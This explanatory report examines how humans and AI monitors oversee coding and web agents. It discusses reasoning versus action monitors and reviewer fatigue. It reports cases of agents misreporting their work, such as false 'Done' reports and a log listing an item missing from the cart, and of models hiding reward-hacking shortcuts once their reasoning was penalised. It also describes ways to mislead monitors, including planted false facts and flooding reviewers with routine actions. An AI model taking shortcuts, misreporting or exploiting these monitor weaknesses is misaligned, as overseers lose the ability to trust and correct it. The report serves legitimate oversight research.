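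OpenAI's monitors were mostly used to find out how or why a model had behaved as it did, and the model's reasoning is a natural place to look for that. Auto mode's classifier instead has to decide whether a user authorized an action. The agent's reasoning is poor evidence of what the user wanted, because an overeager agent may sincerely believe it has permission. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, because blocking actions can stop a model that hides its motives, while monitoring reasoning can catch bad intentions behind actions that look harmless. This leaves a gap when both the action and the reasoning look innocent. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

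An agent's reasoning is also of limited use for catching false reports of completed work. According to *why do models task game*, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive. The reasoning before such a report is typically just "Let me summarize what I've done." A monitor would have to compare the report with the log, as FaithDetector does.

### Four levels of access

People who say that a reviewer can see a model's reasoning may mean quite different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access:

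| What the reviewer sees | What it consists of | What may be missing or added |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | The numbers a model computes as it works | Nothing is missing, but much is hard to interpret |
| Raw reasoning | The text a model writes before its answer | It may omit or misstate what led to the answer |
| Provider's summary | A shortened or filtered version of that text | It may lose doubts, dead ends and corrections, and add false coherence or unsupported claims |
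| User-facing explanation | The account in the final answer or report | It may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy |

Suppose the database agent's raw reasoning includes "the backup probably ran, though the log is ambiguous". A summary might shorten this to "checked the backup, then deleted the tables". An engineer who read the original would check the backup herself, but the summary would give her no reason to. Li and colleagues tested only internal activity and raw reasoning, so their claims about what summaries and explanations lose rest on argument rather than measurement.

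Outside reviewers can run open-weight models themselves, so they can examine all the internal activity and raw reasoning. Customers of proprietary models often get a summary or only the final explanation. For its December 2025 comparison, OpenAI used three models from other developers whose full reasoning was accessible: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. The last two are open-weight, and the Claude model was no longer Anthropic's newest.

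Reviewers can negotiate for more data, as METR did when it obtained non-public data for its November review of Anthropic's risk report, but they still depend on the developer to hand over the real record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists reasoning monitoring among twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, and rates none of them as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

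### Having the evidence and using it

A reviewing model can judge badly even when it sees everything. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about whether the code was vulnerable to attack, that model's answer, and the reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On analyses from the main model in the study, the jury chose the right label 42 percent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time.

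In one case, the analysis claimed that a marker hidden inside a piece of text would make a program underestimate the space needed to copy it. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same marker, so the copy fits. All three models on the jury accepted the analysis, although two human reviewers rejected it. A human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with those labels. The jury therefore failed to use evidence that was usable. All three models were older than the best available in late 2026.

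Trusted facts can also make a monitor look more capable than it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in 237 solutions to hard physics problems. Giving the models the correct final answer raised their average accuracy from 64 to 80 percent, on a measure that weights flawed and sound solutions equally. But the models caught more errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, and caught no more than before in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

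Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors false answers and told them these were correct. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the share of such solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83 percent of these new false alarms, the monitor blamed a particular sound step in the middle of the solution.

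The models wrote the solutions as explanations on request, so the results may not carry over to raw reasoning. But they suggest that giving a monitor extra facts can be risky. A monitor told that a backup exists may stop looking for signs that it doesn't. If the agent can alter the source of that fact, it can influence the monitor more effectively than it could with any argument.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

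Raw reasoning is most useful when a model has no incentive to make it look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally created such an incentive in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

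If the 26 percent means that the model took more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore did much more to hide shortcuts than to prevent them. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught up to 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start but no more than 64 percent at the end.

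This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. An outside reviewer who reads a model's reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model as well as what the reasoning contains.

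In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that rewards can favour self-serving reasoning even when they don't depend on the reasoning directly. OpenAI looked for such an effect in two of its large training runs and found no substantial loss of monitorability, but doesn't rule one out for larger runs.

### Who writes each part of the view

Whether a piece of the record helps a monitor depends largely on who wrote it and what that writer had to gain:

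| Part of the record | Who writes it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user | In a subagent's record, another agent may have written them |
| Commands | The agent | The agent can disguise them, but they still have to do their work |
| Tool outputs | Programs, files and websites | Attackers can plant instructions in them |
| Agent's messages | The agent | Training may reward whatever readers approve of |
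| Raw reasoning | The agent | Penalties or rewards may reach it during training |
| Facts looked up for the monitor | Software outside the agent | The agent may have access to the source |

Most of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's comes from the kind of text each reviewing model saw. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it saw the agent's messages, which training may have made persuasive, and tool outputs, which anyone might have written. OpenAI's monitors did better when they saw the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI tries not to penalize. An agent writes both its messages and its reasoning, but it normally has more to gain by making the messages look good. Google's accident gave the agent as much to gain by making its reasoning look good, and the reasoning became less informative.

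An agent's commands are relatively hard to falsify, because an agent that wants to delete a table has to issue a command that deletes it. It can still hide the deletion in a script, so the classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it will do rather than how it looks.

For the database, the company could use two monitors. One would see the engineer's messages, the agent's commands and a few facts looked up by trusted software, and could block a deletion. The other would read the agent's raw reasoning and alert the engineer to anything suspicious, but the agent's developer would keep this second monitor's verdicts out of training. The developer may be tempted to train on them anyway, since a monitor that catches bad behaviour looks like a convenient source of penalties.

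The company would also have to check whether the reasoning was still informative. Google needed a separate way to recognize shortcuts in the solutions to tell that its model had stopped mentioning them. Similarly, the engineer could take the deletions that turned out to be wrong and count how many the agent's reasoning had given any sign of.

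## What people catch when they check an agent's steps

When a monitor alerts the engineer to a suspicious deletion, she still has to decide what to do. How well people make such decisions depends partly on what they have to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this question, each with twelve participants, by a team from Microsoft and the University of Washington. The team used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists every step it takes, along with screenshots and short summaries.

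### A log that contradicted the shopping cart

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could steer it as it worked. The outcome was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

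The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

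A reader can catch the missing item by comparing the log with the cart. But she can catch an assumption only if she knows the agent had a choice to make, and a list of completed steps may not show that.

### Three shorter displays

Participants found the step list wordy and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, called "citation", was a short text that justified the answer and linked to screenshots. The third, called "specification", listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each display, and could still open the full step list:

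| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable because it had gone to a sensible website and taken the steps they would have taken. A flowchart easily gives that impression and leaves out the details that would correct it. But each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

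### Faster checks, misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers kept the step list and added the requirements and assumptions below it. Each entry linked to the matching step and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this design for four and the plain step list for the other four.

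When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the step list, an effect size of −0.65. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across all answers, participants were only 12 seconds faster with the new design (−0.29). Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent (0.18), which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new design (0.85).

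The published averages are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts:

| | Step list | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught exactly as many errors with either display. The new design's small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that they had rejected with the step list. With the step list, they were also less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubts were a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new design, so an engineer could no longer rely on her doubts to decide which answers to double-check.

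The check marks may be one reason. The researchers prepared the display by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark. Many participants checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

With so few participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new design could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the time needed to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, and the one for misplaced confidence from 0.01 to 1.88. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before. They could also redo a task themselves in the browser, which few people would do in everyday use.

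### One dangerous command in a long session

In a much larger study of a simpler question, Anthropic tested whether people would stop a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

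The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six, or about 5 percent, of those it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

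Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so an engineer working on her company's database might do better. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though this isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

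Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of single commands. A plan describes the whole task in words, and users see it while they are still thinking about the task. But they also reject plans because they want something done differently, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone.

### When one more alert does harm

*Oversight Has a Capacity* expresses fatigue as a formula. Suppose a reviewer can give full attention to C requests. Her chance of judging request number ℓ correctly is then

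r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

She makes no mistakes in the first C requests. Each request after that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent.

Let C be 25, and suppose the database agent proposes 100 actions in a day, of which ten are dangerous. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends the top of the list to the engineer. The ranking is imperfect: the top 25 include seven of the dangerous actions, the top 50 include nine, and the top 75 include all ten. The rest go ahead without review. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through her queue, she can expect these results:

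| Actions sent to her | Dangerous ones among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 |
| 75 | 10 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Sending the reviewer 50 requests instead of 25 helps, because two additional dangerous actions reach her and she is still fairly alert. Beyond 50, her loss of attention does more harm than the software's misses would have.

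The rise and fall follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The paper's simulation applied the curve to 125 coding actions, two thirds of them dangerous. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 percent when every action went to the reviewer.

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the formula assumes, even when they were fresh. If the engineer stops 17 percent of the dangerous actions among her first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, sending her 50 is still the best of the four options, but she stops only 1.5 of the ten. When she catches so few, making each request easier to judge would help much more than finding the ideal number of requests.

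An attacker can also deliberately tire the reviewer. In the simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the software sends 88 percent of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40 percent of the time. If it sends 26 percent, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 routine actions.

### What developers choose to inspect

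Developers already ration their attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done.
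- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they knew little about.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But developers can't tell from a plan whether the agent followed it. Tests can miss mistakes too. The coding agent that reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests. Developers who trust the agent in areas they don't know well stop checking where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

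Permission requests get uneven attention too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Most looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77 percent) and at unexpected requests (64 percent). A third said they had become less careful over time.

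These habits help with commands that look dangerous, but not with ones that look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. One such prompt was for running a setup script, which looks like a normal part of installing software but can contain any code.

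People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kind of action without a close look. So did 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This habit was more common among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents (70 percent) than among those who hadn't (43 percent). Only a fifth of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

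Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and access to secrets without careful review. The data are self-reports from volunteers, so they can't show that reading diffs makes anyone more careful.

Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the work and checks the agent's steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology lab that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result passed the lab's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

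### What a report has to give its reader

Reading every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They argue for showing people a few cues they can act on. In the fly lab, one cue is a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong. But the plot still looks normal if every label is one video frame off.

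Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured which information helps people judge a request. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

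| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

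Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated effect is a 7.9-point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

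The statements of consequence in this experiment were always correct. They were designed to come from software that records the agent's commands and traces which files were used to produce others, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations (89 percent). It reported missing evidence for six more, and a reviewer would get no warning about the remaining seven. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include wrong summaries. The Microsoft display already contained some wrong check marks, and its users became more confident when they were wrong.

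For a proposed deletion, the engineer's report should therefore state what the agent assumed, such as that a table nobody has opened for a year is expired. It should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find, such as confirmation of a backup, so that the engineer doesn't assume the backup succeeded. Each claim should link to a record that the agent didn't write. In the pizza order, that record was the cart, and a link to it beside "three items added" would have made the error easy to spot.

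She should also have few decisions to make. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests take 55 minutes. One way to reduce the number is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. Letting users write standing rules seems less promising. In Salerno and colleagues' *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the rules they wrote told the agent to ask, so they still had to make the decisions later. The rules also blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

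Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewing related actions as a batch. The engineer could approve deleting forty expired logs in one decision, as long as trusted software separately lists any table that isn't an expired log. Otherwise, the engineer could unknowingly approve deleting the orders table as one of the forty.

They also propose planting known errors to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. The company could occasionally send the engineer a fake request to delete a live table, which the permission system would refuse whatever she answered. If she approves it, she needs a break or a shorter queue. Over a few months, the company could also use her answers to measure how quickly her attention fades, and set the number of requests from that instead of an assumed curve.
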